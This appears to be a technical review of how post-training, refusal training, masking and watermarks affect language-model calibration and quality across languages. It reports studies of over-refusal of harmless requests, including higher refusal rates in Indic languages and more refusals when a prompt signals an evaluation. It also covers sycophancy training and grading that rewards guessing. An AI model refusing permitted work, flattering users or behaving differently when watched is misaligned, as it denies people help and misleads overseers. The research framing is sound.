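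A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. If the model lowered its confidence to 75% on all 100 answers, the ECE would return to 0, but nobody could tell from the confidence which 25 were wrong. A second measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information and 1 when it separates right from wrong perfectly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins, and that researchers rarely justify this choice.

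The format of the test matters even more. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave GPT-4o short factual questions with and without four answer options. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.450 without options and 0.037 with them, while accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. If nearly all of the error without options was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 80% without options and between 70% and 77% with them, so it changed little even though the model was wrong more than twice as often without options. A before-and-after comparison of calibration is therefore meaningful only if the test stays the same.

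### Before and after preference training

The best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training (all the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Two plots show the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, sorted into bins, against the share of those options that were correct. The two matched closely before post-training but diverged significantly afterwards. The model's average score on a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the loss of calibration.

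The plots cover only GPT-4, one multiple-choice test and one measure of confidence. GPT-4's post-training combined instruction following, human preferences and refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Later work found similar damage in open models. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 in four models after preference training. They call this a universal issue, but they chose these models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B, whose calibration was decent. They argue that preference training pushes a model to favour the chosen reply more than people's actual preferences justify, and that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice options.

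A short calculation shows why training on rewards can do this. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, for which A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Ordinary pretraining minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer, and the best the model can do is to give A a probability of 0.7. Now suppose it gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. With probability q on A, its expected reward is

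0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model should always answer A. Its sampled answers are then right 70% of the time instead of 58%, so accuracy improves while the confidence of 100% becomes 30 points too high.

### Which part of post-training is to blame

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turned this difference between objectives into a theory and tested it in over 650 experiments. They measured confidence by sampling 50 replies per question at a temperature of 1, grouping them by meaning, and checking how many agreed. They argue that if a raw model were right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its replies agree, lowering the probability of the most common answer would reduce its training loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can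 predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

Nearly all the raw models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The raw model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were both fairly well calibrated. The fine-tuned version became significantly worse calibrated after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training.

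An older paper, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found the damage at a different stage. Instruction fine-tuning did significant harm to calibration, and reinforcement learning from human feedback added little. The two results are compatible because Nakkiran's theory covers only questions like those in the training data, and the 2023 paper found that narrow synthetic data did the most harm. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also found that calibration could change considerably after one pass over a fine-tuning dataset, and that it varied with the random seed.

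Reinforcement learning does not inherently harm calibration either. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) based the reward on how clearly the model preferred its chosen tokens to the alternatives, and calibration improved without a loss of accuracy. The objective and the data therefore seem to matter more than what the training stage is called.

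Calibration damage that appears on one measure can also be absent on another. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten replies to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. For one model, all ten replies had the same meaning on 40% of the questions. Agreement between replies cannot help separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions, because it is always 100%. But the share was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 1.0% for a version of Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. A Tulu version of the same Llama model had an ECE of 0.195 in Xiao's multiple-choice test, so its token probabilities were badly overconfident even though replies from this family of models to open questions still varied.

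### Grading that rewards guessing

The calculation above assumed that the model must answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to models that can say "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of success beats abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Optimising a model for such tests therefore teaches it to guess.

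Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure should then abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while a model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.5. With a target of zero, wrong answers lose no points, as on an ordinary test.

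However, Kalai and colleagues prove that even a calibrated raw model must make some errors. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because nothing in the data would let it infer them. Post-training could reduce these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Their claim about benchmarks is an argument from incentives, and they did not train matched models under the two grading schemes.

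Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) found no collapse when it tested a bad reward more directly. The study used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.38). A version fine-tuned on correct answers scored 0.099.

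Sahoo attributes the small effect to the model's resistance to the training, since it corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts in a check before training. The choice of measurement may also matter, because the reward favoured confident language, while the test measured the probabilities of the letters A to D on questions without a planted answer. The model could have learned to sound certain without any change in those probabilities.

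### Refusal training

No experiment seems to have compared a model's calibration before and after training it only to refuse harmful requests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) comes closest, with a brief test of models trained with human feedback to be both helpful and harmless. These models looked very miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. In a choice between two answers, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. The training had apparently made the models overconfident without destroying the information in their probabilities. The test can't separate the effect of training for harmlessness from that of training for helpfulness.

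Other studies train models to decline questions they can't answer, or test whether they do, which is a different skill. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), all the models trained to decline did worse than the untrained ones when the researchers examined their confidence. *RefusalBench* (2025) asked models for their confidence on questions about supplied documents, some of which called for a refusal. Models were somewhat better calibrated when they declined, with an ECE between 0.226 and 0.519 for refusals and between 0.406 and 0.580 for answers. This was not a before-and-after comparison, however.

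For harmful requests, the effect of refusal training on calibration can only be inferred from how the training works. It raises the probability of replies that open with words like "Sorry". The usual multiple-choice measurement would not detect this, because it rescales the probabilities of A to D to add up to one. If a model gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.6, A 0.3 and the other letters 0.1 together, its measured confidence in A would be 75%, although it would usually refuse. Training on short, flat refusals might also make a model's answers to harmless questions sound more or less certain, but the direction can't be inferred from the mechanism.

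Scoring rules can also affect measured calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on four-option questions, scores every refusal as an answer given with 25% confidence. Most refusals came on questions that required looking up words in a text, and most of those refusals were over copyright. The benchmark therefore counted these copyright refusals as uncertainty about the answer.

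Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that over-refusal is a form of miscalibration, in which the model overestimates the probability that a request is harmful. This fits cases where the model misreads a harmless word as a sign of harm. But a model with accurate estimates can still refuse harmless requests if its threshold for refusing is low, and better calibration would not prevent those refusals. A count of refusals alone can't distinguish the two causes.

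### Masking and filters

Masking can make a model look more certain than it is, because it rescales the probabilities that remain. Suppose a model classifies a comment and gives "Joy" a probability of 0.06, "Sadness" 0.01 and other words 0.93. If the mask permits only the two labels, the probability of "Joy" becomes 0.86. That is reasonable or even too low if the other words were mostly "delight" and "thrill", but overconfident if they were "unclear" and "neutral", because the mask has then removed the words that expressed doubt.

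*The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) measured the result with two small models. When Qwen3-1.7B sorted comments into 28 emotions with ordinary masking, the ECE was 0.574. When the researchers also counted the probability of words with similar meanings towards each label, the ECE fell to 0.069. On a test of toxic comments, it fell from 0.482 to 0.108. Both methods force the model to choose a label, and the paper has no unmasked baseline, so the high ECE can't all be attributed to masking. The model was also poor at the emotion task, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.229, so almost any confident answer would have looked overconfident.

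Masking also distorts agreement between samples. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns equal probability to all three-digit binary strings, under a rule that allows exactly one 1. With masking, 100 appears half the time and 001 and 010 a quarter each. Someone who sampled repeatedly would conclude that the model assigns 100 a higher probability, when the difference comes entirely from using masking to enforce the rule.

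A format that leaves no room for reasoning could lower a raw model's accuracy while improving its calibration. This is an inference from a finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that raw models were calibrated on school mathematics when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. After reasoning, the models' most common answer was nearly always right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy warranted. Post-trained models, which are the ones developers release, were often miscalibrated either way.

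Output filters can affect calibration only by changing which replies get through. This is also an inference. Suppose 60% of a model's replies to a chemistry question give answer X and 40% give answer Y, and a filter blocks half of the replies with X because they name an explosive. Y now makes up 57% of the remaining replies, so a program that takes a majority vote would choose Y instead of X because of the filter. When a filter blocks replies regardless of their answer, the proportions stay the same.

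### Repeated samples under one watermark key

For a single reply, the proofs imply that a distortion-free watermark should not affect calibration on average over keys. A green-list watermark should affect it. In the earlier example with δ = 2, a correct token with a probability of 0.90 appears only 83% of the time on average. If software reads the model's confidence before the watermark is applied, that figure would be about seven percentage points too high. These numbers come from a calculation for one token with one rival, not from a measurement.

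When a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, the Gumbel scheme with one key tends to give the same reply each time, as *GumbelSoft* (2024) pointed out. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the use of agreement between replies as a sign of confidence. It tested the default watermark in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. This watermark applies the Gumbel scheme with one key and masks repeated contexts only within a reply. Qwen2.5-7B answered 600 trivia questions and 600 school mathematics problems ten times each at a temperature of 1.

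In the table, "identical" is the share of questions with ten identical replies, and "majority right" is the accuracy of the most common answer. The AUROC measures how well the size of the majority separates right answers from wrong ones. Each cell gives the value without the watermark, then the value with it.

| Task and format | Identical | Majority right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | 36% → 100% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 0.83 → 0.50 |
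| Trivia, reasoning first | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 0.87 → 0.52 |
| Trivia, JSON | 0% → 99% | 59.3% → 54.4% | 0.85 → 0.50 |
| Mathematics, plain | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 0.89 → 0.82 |
| Mathematics, JSON | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 0.91 → 0.76 |

On trivia, agreement among the replies was no longer a useful sign of confidence, because they agreed whether or not they were right. The majority answer was also less accurate, since a vote among ten identical replies is no more accurate than a single reply.

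The mathematics results show a less obvious problem. Long solutions usually diverge, because a repeated context within a reply introduces true randomness. But each reply then reaches a stock phrase such as "The answer is". If the watermark computes its pseudorandom numbers from the last four tokens, all the replies get the same numbers again just as the model chooses the answer. JSON makes this worse because it adds more fixed text. Guo and colleagues prove that adding random text to the prompt can't prevent the numbers from matching at such a phrase.

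TextSeal switches randomly between two keys, which only partly solves this problem. When two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, two independently sampled replies agree 52% of the time. Replies generated with a single key and the same context always agree, and those generated with TextSeal's default setting in vLLM agree 91% of the time. The model still gave ten identical replies to 69% of the short trivia questions, and the AUROC was 0.69.

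### How far calibration can be restored

Using a separate key for each reply removes the dependence between samples but weakens detection. On mathematics in JSON, the detector caught 33.1% of replies at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 51.6% for a single key. Keeping one list of used contexts for all ten replies also works, but it leaves so much text unmarked that the detector caught only 28.6%. Guo and colleagues' scheme keeps the shared list and computes the pseudorandom numbers partly from words further back, so that replies collide less often. In theory, its replies are fully independent. The detector caught significantly more replies with this scheme than with separate keys in 21 of 26 combinations of model, task and format. A provider can therefore make agreement between replies usable as a signal again, but the watermark becomes somewhat harder to detect.

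Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for calibration damage from preference training. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest ECE on a set of questions with known answers and uses it to compute confidence. Scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so it can't affect accuracy when the model picks the most likely one. Xiao and colleagues compared it with calibration-aware fine-tuning, in which they briefly trained each model on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the ECE on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training.

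| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning removed 65% to 88% of the calibration error on familiar material and slightly raised accuracy. On the unfamiliar test, it clearly beat temperature scaling for only two of the four models. Judges comparing the fine-tuned models' replies with the originals had no consistent preference, so the fine-tuning did not obviously undo the preference training. A heavier version raised the Tulu model's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left an ECE of 0.090. These calibration results cover only the choice of answer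 letter in multiple-choice tests and may not carry over to a paragraph of advice.

In Sahoo's experiment, a correction fitted on 200 questions lowered the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 on the other 800. The original model's ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.060, so the sycophantic model was better calibrated after correction. Sahoo instead stresses that its ECE was still higher than the 0.037 of the version trained on correct answers, but a difference of 0.005 on 800 questions is too small to mean much.

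Users never see the rescaled probabilities, so the confidence a model states has to be corrected separately. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to state a confidence based on how consistent its answers were. Training on the raw consistency scores carried the model's overconfidence over into its statements, but overconfidence fell when the researchers first converted each score into the accuracy observed at that level of consistency. The conversion requires questions with known answers, and it would become outdated if a watermark or a lower temperature later changed the model's consistency.

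### Why calibration rarely appears in model reports

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included a calibration score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration suffers because developers optimise what they measure. Hu and colleagues likewise want calibration to become a primary target of both training and evaluation.

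The repairs support this argument, since calibration improved whenever researchers trained for it. But the argument doesn't establish that current models are worse calibrated than GPT-4 was in 2023, and developers may measure calibration without publishing the results. *ConfidenceBench* found large differences between recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of stated confidence and was clearly more confident when it was right, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%.

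Developers could publish a calibration score for most existing benchmarks with little extra work, because the benchmarks already record whether each answer is right and need only a confidence for each one. Developers would still have to choose which measure of confidence to use. Token probabilities on MMLU, which the GPT-4 report used, would not show whether a chatbot that says "I am 95% sure" is right 95% of the time. They would also not show whether agreement among ten watermarked replies is a good measure of confidence, since the replies can agree because they share a watermark key.

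## Differences between languages

Most of the experiments on watermarks, formats and safety training use English text. Developers also tune models, tokenizers, detectors and filters largely on English, so a measure that does little harm to a model's capability or calibration in English may do more in other languages.

Tokenisation is one reason a watermark can do more damage in some languages than in others. A tokenizer keeps common English words whole but often splits words of other languages into several pieces, so a sentence with the same meaning takes more tokens, any of which the watermark could spoil. If a watermark had a 1% chance of spoiling each token, it would damage about 18% of 20-token sentences and 40% of 50-token ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because the later pieces of a word are easy to predict.

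Grammar matters too, because a watermark can steer the text only where the model has a choice. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the English words "a quiet", which are almost always followed by a noun. After a Korean noun with an object marker, the next word can be a verb, an adverbial or part of a modifying clause.

A model trained on little text in a language makes more mistakes in it and may slip into another language. Detectors and filters compare a score with a threshold, and ordinary text in other languages may score higher or lower than ordinary English text.

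### An audit of eleven languages

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarks in English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The watermarks were the green list, SynthID's tournament, DipMark, Unigram, XSIR and EXPEdit. Unigram uses one fixed green list. XSIR puts words with the same meaning in different languages on the same list so that the mark can survive translation. EXPEdit is distortion-free and replaces the random draw.

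The audit tested Mistral-NeMo-12B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in a raw and an instruction-tuned version. The raw models continued the same sentences translated into all eleven languages, so the content was constant. The tuned models answered prompts written by native speakers, which is closer to real use, but the prompts differed between languages. The audit covers about 200,000 pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked texts, 500 for every combination.

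All eleven languages belong to the two best-resourced tiers of a standard classification, so the audit doesn't cover minority languages, where tokenizers and models are usually weaker.

### One threshold for every language

Nemecek and colleagues first set one detection threshold for each watermark and model, so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts pooled across languages. For raw models, this worked well with four of the six watermarks. The average detection rate was above 93% for every model, and the lowest rate for any language was 79.8%, for Turkish.

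With Unigram on Gemma, however, the detector caught none of the marked texts in any language, although the watermark was clearly present. A marked text scored higher than an unmarked one 98.6% of the time. The detector failed because some of Gemma's unmarked texts had switched out of the requested language and scored very high. The pool contained 5,500 unmarked texts, so about 55 of these were enough to set the threshold. They raised it from 4.53 to 14.14, above the scores of nearly all marked texts.

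Setting a separate threshold for each language restored detection to at least 95% in nine languages but left it at zero in Hindi and Vietnamese, because a few stray texts can determine a threshold based on 500 texts. After the researchers removed the stray texts, detection with the shared threshold averaged 98.7%.

XSIR on Qwen failed for a different reason, which removing the stray texts did not fix. The shared threshold caught 82% of marked texts in Hindi, 17% in English and 5% in Portuguese. With separate thresholds, detection rose to 96% in Portuguese but fell to about 53% in Hindi. The Hindi threshold must therefore be higher than the shared one, so the shared threshold wrongly flagged more than 1% of ordinary Hindi texts. If all the false alarms in the pool were in Hindi, the Hindi false positive rate would be 11%. An overall false positive rate of 1% can therefore mean a much higher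 rate for one group of writers. Developers also worry about this for people writing English as a second language.

Detection was much worse for instruction-tuned models, the kind that companies release. Average detection was below 70% in 16 of 18 combinations of watermark and model. For the green list on Mistral, it fell from 99.2% to 62.6%. Separate thresholds changed the average by less than four points in 13 of the 18 combinations, so in most cases the signal itself was weaker, although Nemecek and colleagues call this mostly a calibration problem. On Mistral, the chance that a green-list text outscored an unmarked one also fell, from 99.9% to 95.3%. SynthID performed best, with 90.5% on Mistral and 94.1% on Qwen, but only 60.2% on Gemma.

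Watermarks were not always easiest to detect in English. On the tuned Mistral, EXPEdit's watermark had its lowest detection rate in English, at 23.8%, and Unigram's had its lowest in Spanish, at 2.2%.

Differences in detection followed language families. Differences between families accounted for 89% of the variation for raw models and 88% for tuned ones, compared with about 70% for random groupings of the languages. Both results were statistically significant. The random figure is high because six of the eight families contain only one language, so all their variation counts as between families. The finding therefore rests on English resembling Dutch, and on French, Spanish and Portuguese resembling each other. It can't show, for instance, that other Turkic languages would behave like Turkish.

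### Which languages lose the most quality

The audit measured text quality in three ways. MAUVE compares all the marked texts with all the unmarked ones and is 1 when the two sets are indistinguishable. BERTScore compares the meaning of the marked and unmarked texts written for the same prompt. The perplexity score is the smaller of the two average perplexities divided by the larger, so 0.5 means perplexity doubled or halved.

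The table gives results for the instruction-tuned models. The first number in each cell is the average over eleven languages, and the second is the worst score among them.

| Watermark and model | MAUVE | Perplexity score |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, Mistral | 0.989; Arabic 0.970 | 0.892; Japanese 0.853 |
| Green list, Gemma | 0.990; Arabic 0.959 | 0.967; Hindi 0.941 |
| Green list, Qwen | 0.987; Hindi 0.954 | 0.885; Hindi 0.749 |
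| DipMark, Mistral | 0.992; Arabic 0.956 | 0.937; Arabic 0.836 |
| DipMark, Gemma | 0.997; French 0.991 | 0.982; Dutch 0.946 |
| DipMark, Qwen | 0.994; French 0.985 | 0.925; Turkish 0.853 |
| SynthID, Mistral | 0.721; Arabic 0.066 | 0.595; Arabic 0.185 |
| SynthID, Gemma | 0.994; French 0.979 | 0.931; Chinese 0.885 |
| SynthID, Qwen | 0.833; Turkish 0.237 | 0.645; Turkish 0.442 |

Six watermarks, three models, two versions and three measures give 108 comparisons. Turkish fared worst in 28 of them, Arabic in 26, Hindi in 18 and Vietnamese in 10. English and Portuguese never fared worst. Some of these gaps are tiny, as with French under DipMark, but Arabic and Turkish lost a lot under SynthID.

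Part of the loss is that watermarked models answered less often in the language of the prompt, which users would notice. Without a watermark, the tuned Mistral model answered Arabic prompts in Arabic 67.6% of the time. The six watermarks lowered that rate by an average of 15.6 points. Qwen's rate fell by 15.0 points in Arabic and 13.5 in Turkish. In English, the rate fell by 0.9 points for Mistral and 2.0 for Qwen.

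SynthID and EXPEdit did the most damage, which is surprising because both are distortion-free schemes. For the raw models, SynthID's perplexity score averaged about 0.3, meaning perplexity changed by a factor of more than three. The distortion-free guarantee is an average over keys, so one key can shift the results, but a change this large suggests another cause, such as repetitive text or an implementation problem. When Park and colleagues tested SynthID on smaller tuned models, its median perplexity changed by less than half a point on average. The audit is therefore weak evidence that SynthID inherently harms Arabic or Turkish text this much.

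Quality did not reliably vary with language family, although detection did. For raw models, differences between families accounted for 69% of the variation in MAUVE, about what chance would produce. The share was 91% for tuned models, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Tokenisation explains some of the gaps. Across languages and models, the number of tokens per sentence accounted for 39% of the variation in MAUVE for the green list on raw models, but only 3% for SynthID, which had some of the largest gaps. A small test with the raw Qwen2.5-72B also suggests that tokenisation isn't the whole explanation. This model uses the same tokenizer as the 7B model, so the number of tokens per sentence was unchanged, but SynthID's average MAUVE rose from 0.183 to 0.386. The larger model did not close the detection gap. For the green list, the lowest detection rate in any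 language fell from 88.0% to 79.4%.

The ranking of languages also depends on the metric. For the green list, MAUVE and the perplexity score ranked the languages in almost unrelated orders. The perplexity score depends on a second model, which may handle some languages better than others. For Hindi text that the raw Gemma generated with SynthID, the score was 0.27 with one scoring model and 0.51 with another.

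### Human judgments in five languages

Sander and colleagues used human raters, who don't need a reference model, to compare answers with and without TextSeal in five languages. Three native-level speakers rated each pair of answers, with 2,000 pairs in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The last column shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Language | Preferred marked | Preferred unmarked | Both bad | Raters unanimous | Detected |
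|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.2% | 7.3% | 4.6% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| Arabic | 20.1% | 18.1% | 28.7% | 23.9% | 83.3% |
| Chinese | 8.4% | 7.4% | 27.2% | 48.5% | 79.5% |
| Hindi | 9.1% | 8.9% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Japanese | 14.3% | 13.0% | 22.8% | 17.0% | 51.0% |

None of the differences in preference was significant. The researchers also tested whether watermarked and unwatermarked answers were equivalent, meaning that their preference rates differed by less than five percentage points. Every language passed except Arabic. It narrowly failed because the watermarked answers might have been preferred by as much as 5.2 points, so the failure doesn't indicate that watermarking did harm.

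However, the test was less sensitive outside English. In the other four languages, raters called both answers bad in 23% to 29% of pairs, and a small loss is hard to notice in an answer that is already poor. Unanimous ratings were also much rarer in Japanese and Arabic than in English.

The watermarked model used 28% more reasoning tokens in Arabic and Hindi, 13% more in English and 5% more in Japanese. The share of Japanese answers in the wrong script rose from 7.8% to 9.0%, but the change in wrong-script answers across all languages was not significant.

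### Watermarking existing text

A publisher can also watermark a finished text by having a model rewrite it with the mark. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) did this with Wikipedia paragraphs in four languages, using Llama-3.1-8B and the Gumbel scheme. They raised the temperature to make the mark stronger. In the table, the SBERT model scores similarity to the original text, and a strength of 8 means unwatermarked text would reach the same detection score once in 10⁸ cases.

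| Language | Similarity at temperature 0.8 | At 1.2 | Strength at 0.8 | At 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.960 | 0.946 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Spanish | 0.949 | 0.921 | 1.6 | 20.1 |
| French | 0.946 | 0.911 | 0.8 | 19.7 |
| Russian | 0.908 | 0.836 | 1.4 | 23.7 |

As the temperature rose, similarity fell faster in Spanish, French and Russian than in English, but the mark also became much stronger in those three languages. For the same gain in strength, Spanish and French lost slightly less similarity than English over this range, and only Russian lost more. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a strong mark reduces meaning more in all three languages than in English, but this comparison supports that only for Russian.

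Much of the remaining gap was present at the lowest temperature, where the mark was weak in every language. That part may come from the model's poorer rewriting in other languages rather than from the watermark. The researchers also warn that SBERT may be more accurate in English. Comparing these texts with unmarked rewrites in each language would help separate the watermark's effect from those of poorer rewriting and SBERT's uneven accuracy.

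### A watermark that adapts to grammar

Park and colleagues designed a watermark called LUNA that takes account of differences in grammar. It is a version of SynthID's tournament in which the number of rounds depends on how predictable the next part of speech is:

1. For each language, a program labels the parts of speech in 20,000 texts and counts which ones follow each sequence.
2. LUNA uses these counts to score how evenly the possibilities are spread after a sequence. A sequence that nearly always leads to a noun has a low score.
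3. While the model writes, LUNA looks up the score for the current sequence. It runs 5 rounds if the score is in the lowest quarter, 30 if it is in the highest quarter and 15 otherwise.
4. The detector repeats the lookup from the finished text, without needing the language model.

LUNA sets the number of rounds before the software draws a token, so it keeps the single-token guarantee of the two-per-match tournament. Park and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia and news text in English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic. It changed the median perplexity by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.463 for SynthID and 1.290 for the green list. Its detector caught 98.7% of marked texts at a 5% false positive rate, slightly fewer than SynthID's 99.3%.

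The figure of 0.045 somewhat understates LUNA's effect on perplexity, because the researchers chose the sequence length that gave the smallest change for each language and type of text. With a single length throughout, LUNA's change was between 0.10 and 0.14, still smaller than for any of the eight existing watermarks in the comparison. The SynthID version also ran about 28 rounds at nearly every token, far more than LUNA usually does. When the researchers instead varied SynthID's rounds according to the model's uncertainty, the change was about 0.08, less than LUNA's with a single length. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from adapting the watermark to the text rather than from using grammar to do it. Using grammar does have a practical advantage, because the detector doesn't need a language model.

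LUNA does not yet help the languages with the least data, because it needs a reliable part-of-speech tagger and a large collection of text. Park and colleagues leave low-resource languages to future work.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal also varies between languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared how often models refused harmless prompts in English and in Indic languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. In all 20 comparisons, the model refused more often in the Indic language. The size of the gap is uncertain because the models refused only 1.5% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in English, so a few more or fewer refusals would change the ratio between the two rates a lot.

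For harmful prompts in Indic languages, 10 of the 20 differences in the models' caution were significant, but some were increases and others decreases. In Hindi, explicitly stating that the conversation was an evaluation roughly doubled the odds of refusing a harmless prompt, compared with stating that the model was in real use. Prompts that resemble a test may therefore overstate how often Hindi speakers encounter refusals.

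Weaker refusal in languages with less training data mostly reduces safety rather than usefulness. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in these languages but still answered harmless ones. In signal detection terms, hits fell without a rise in false alarms, so both discriminability and the readiness to refuse fell. The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, so the models still had the information they needed to refuse.

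The amount of training data can't explain every difference. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful sentences without the hate, a legitimate task whose input contains offensive words. False refusals were much more common in Spanish than in Chinese, although both languages have plenty of training data. Sentence length didn't explain the gap, and the researchers suspect that informal language and idioms contribute to it.

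Counting refusals is harder in some languages because a useless reply can look like a refusal. *TukaBench* (2026) gave models harmless prompts in English and six African languages. The models often refused about half of the prompts overall, but the clearest difference between languages was that incoherent or off-topic replies were more common in the African languages. Counting every reply without an answer as a refusal would mistake a model's poor grasp of the language for an effect of safety training.

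*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured the size of this error for harmful requests. Its automatic judge gave the same label to every reply without harmful help, whether or not the reply was a refusal. In a closer check of 200 such replies in Chinese and Hindi, from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40.0% were real refusals. Another 51.5% avoided the request by switching language or were unusable. The problem was smaller in larger models, where real refusals were the largest category in every language.

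### Filters and required formats

There is much less evidence on how output filters and required formats affect different languages. A filter that uses one threshold for every language could make the same kind of errors as a shared watermark detector. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve and it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless English replies. It would block 3.4% of harmless replies in another language or dialect if they scored half a standard deviation higher, and 9.2% if they scored a full standard deviation higher. Measuring the real rates requires harmless text from each group of speakers, labeled by people who know the language or dialect well.

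Tests of the format tax mostly use English questions, so they don't show whether it is higher in other languages. Some constraints could also cause errors in other languages that they don't cause in English. For example, requiring an answer to have exactly four letters helps in an English word puzzle, but many Hindi vowels are written as signs attached to a consonant. Software may reject a correct Hindi answer because it counts the consonant and the sign as two characters where a reader sees one.

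## Measurements on live traffic

Measuring how often a watermark or filter harms ordinary users requires a representative sample of their requests, which only the provider has. The provider can also turn the watermark or filter on for a random share of traffic and compare the results with the rest. Google DeepMind has run such an experiment on a watermark, and Anthropic has published how often its filters block requests or divert them to a weaker model.

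### The Gemini experiment

Before Google added the SynthID watermark to its Gemini chatbot, Dathathri and colleagues tested it on live traffic. They sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They used the distortion-free setting and masked repeated contexts within each reply, so the experiment provides no evidence about the stronger, distortionary settings.

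Across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percentage points higher with the watermark, and their thumbs-down rate was 0.02 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Both rates are shares of the ratings users gave, not of all responses. The two shares add up to 100%, so the two differences are a single result, and rounding presumably explains why they don't match exactly. The precision depends on the number of ratings, which is probably far below 20 million because most people never rate a reply. If users rated one response in a hundred, and 70% of the ratings were positive, each version would have about 100,000 ratings and the margin of error would be about 0.4 points, 20 times the larger of the two differences.

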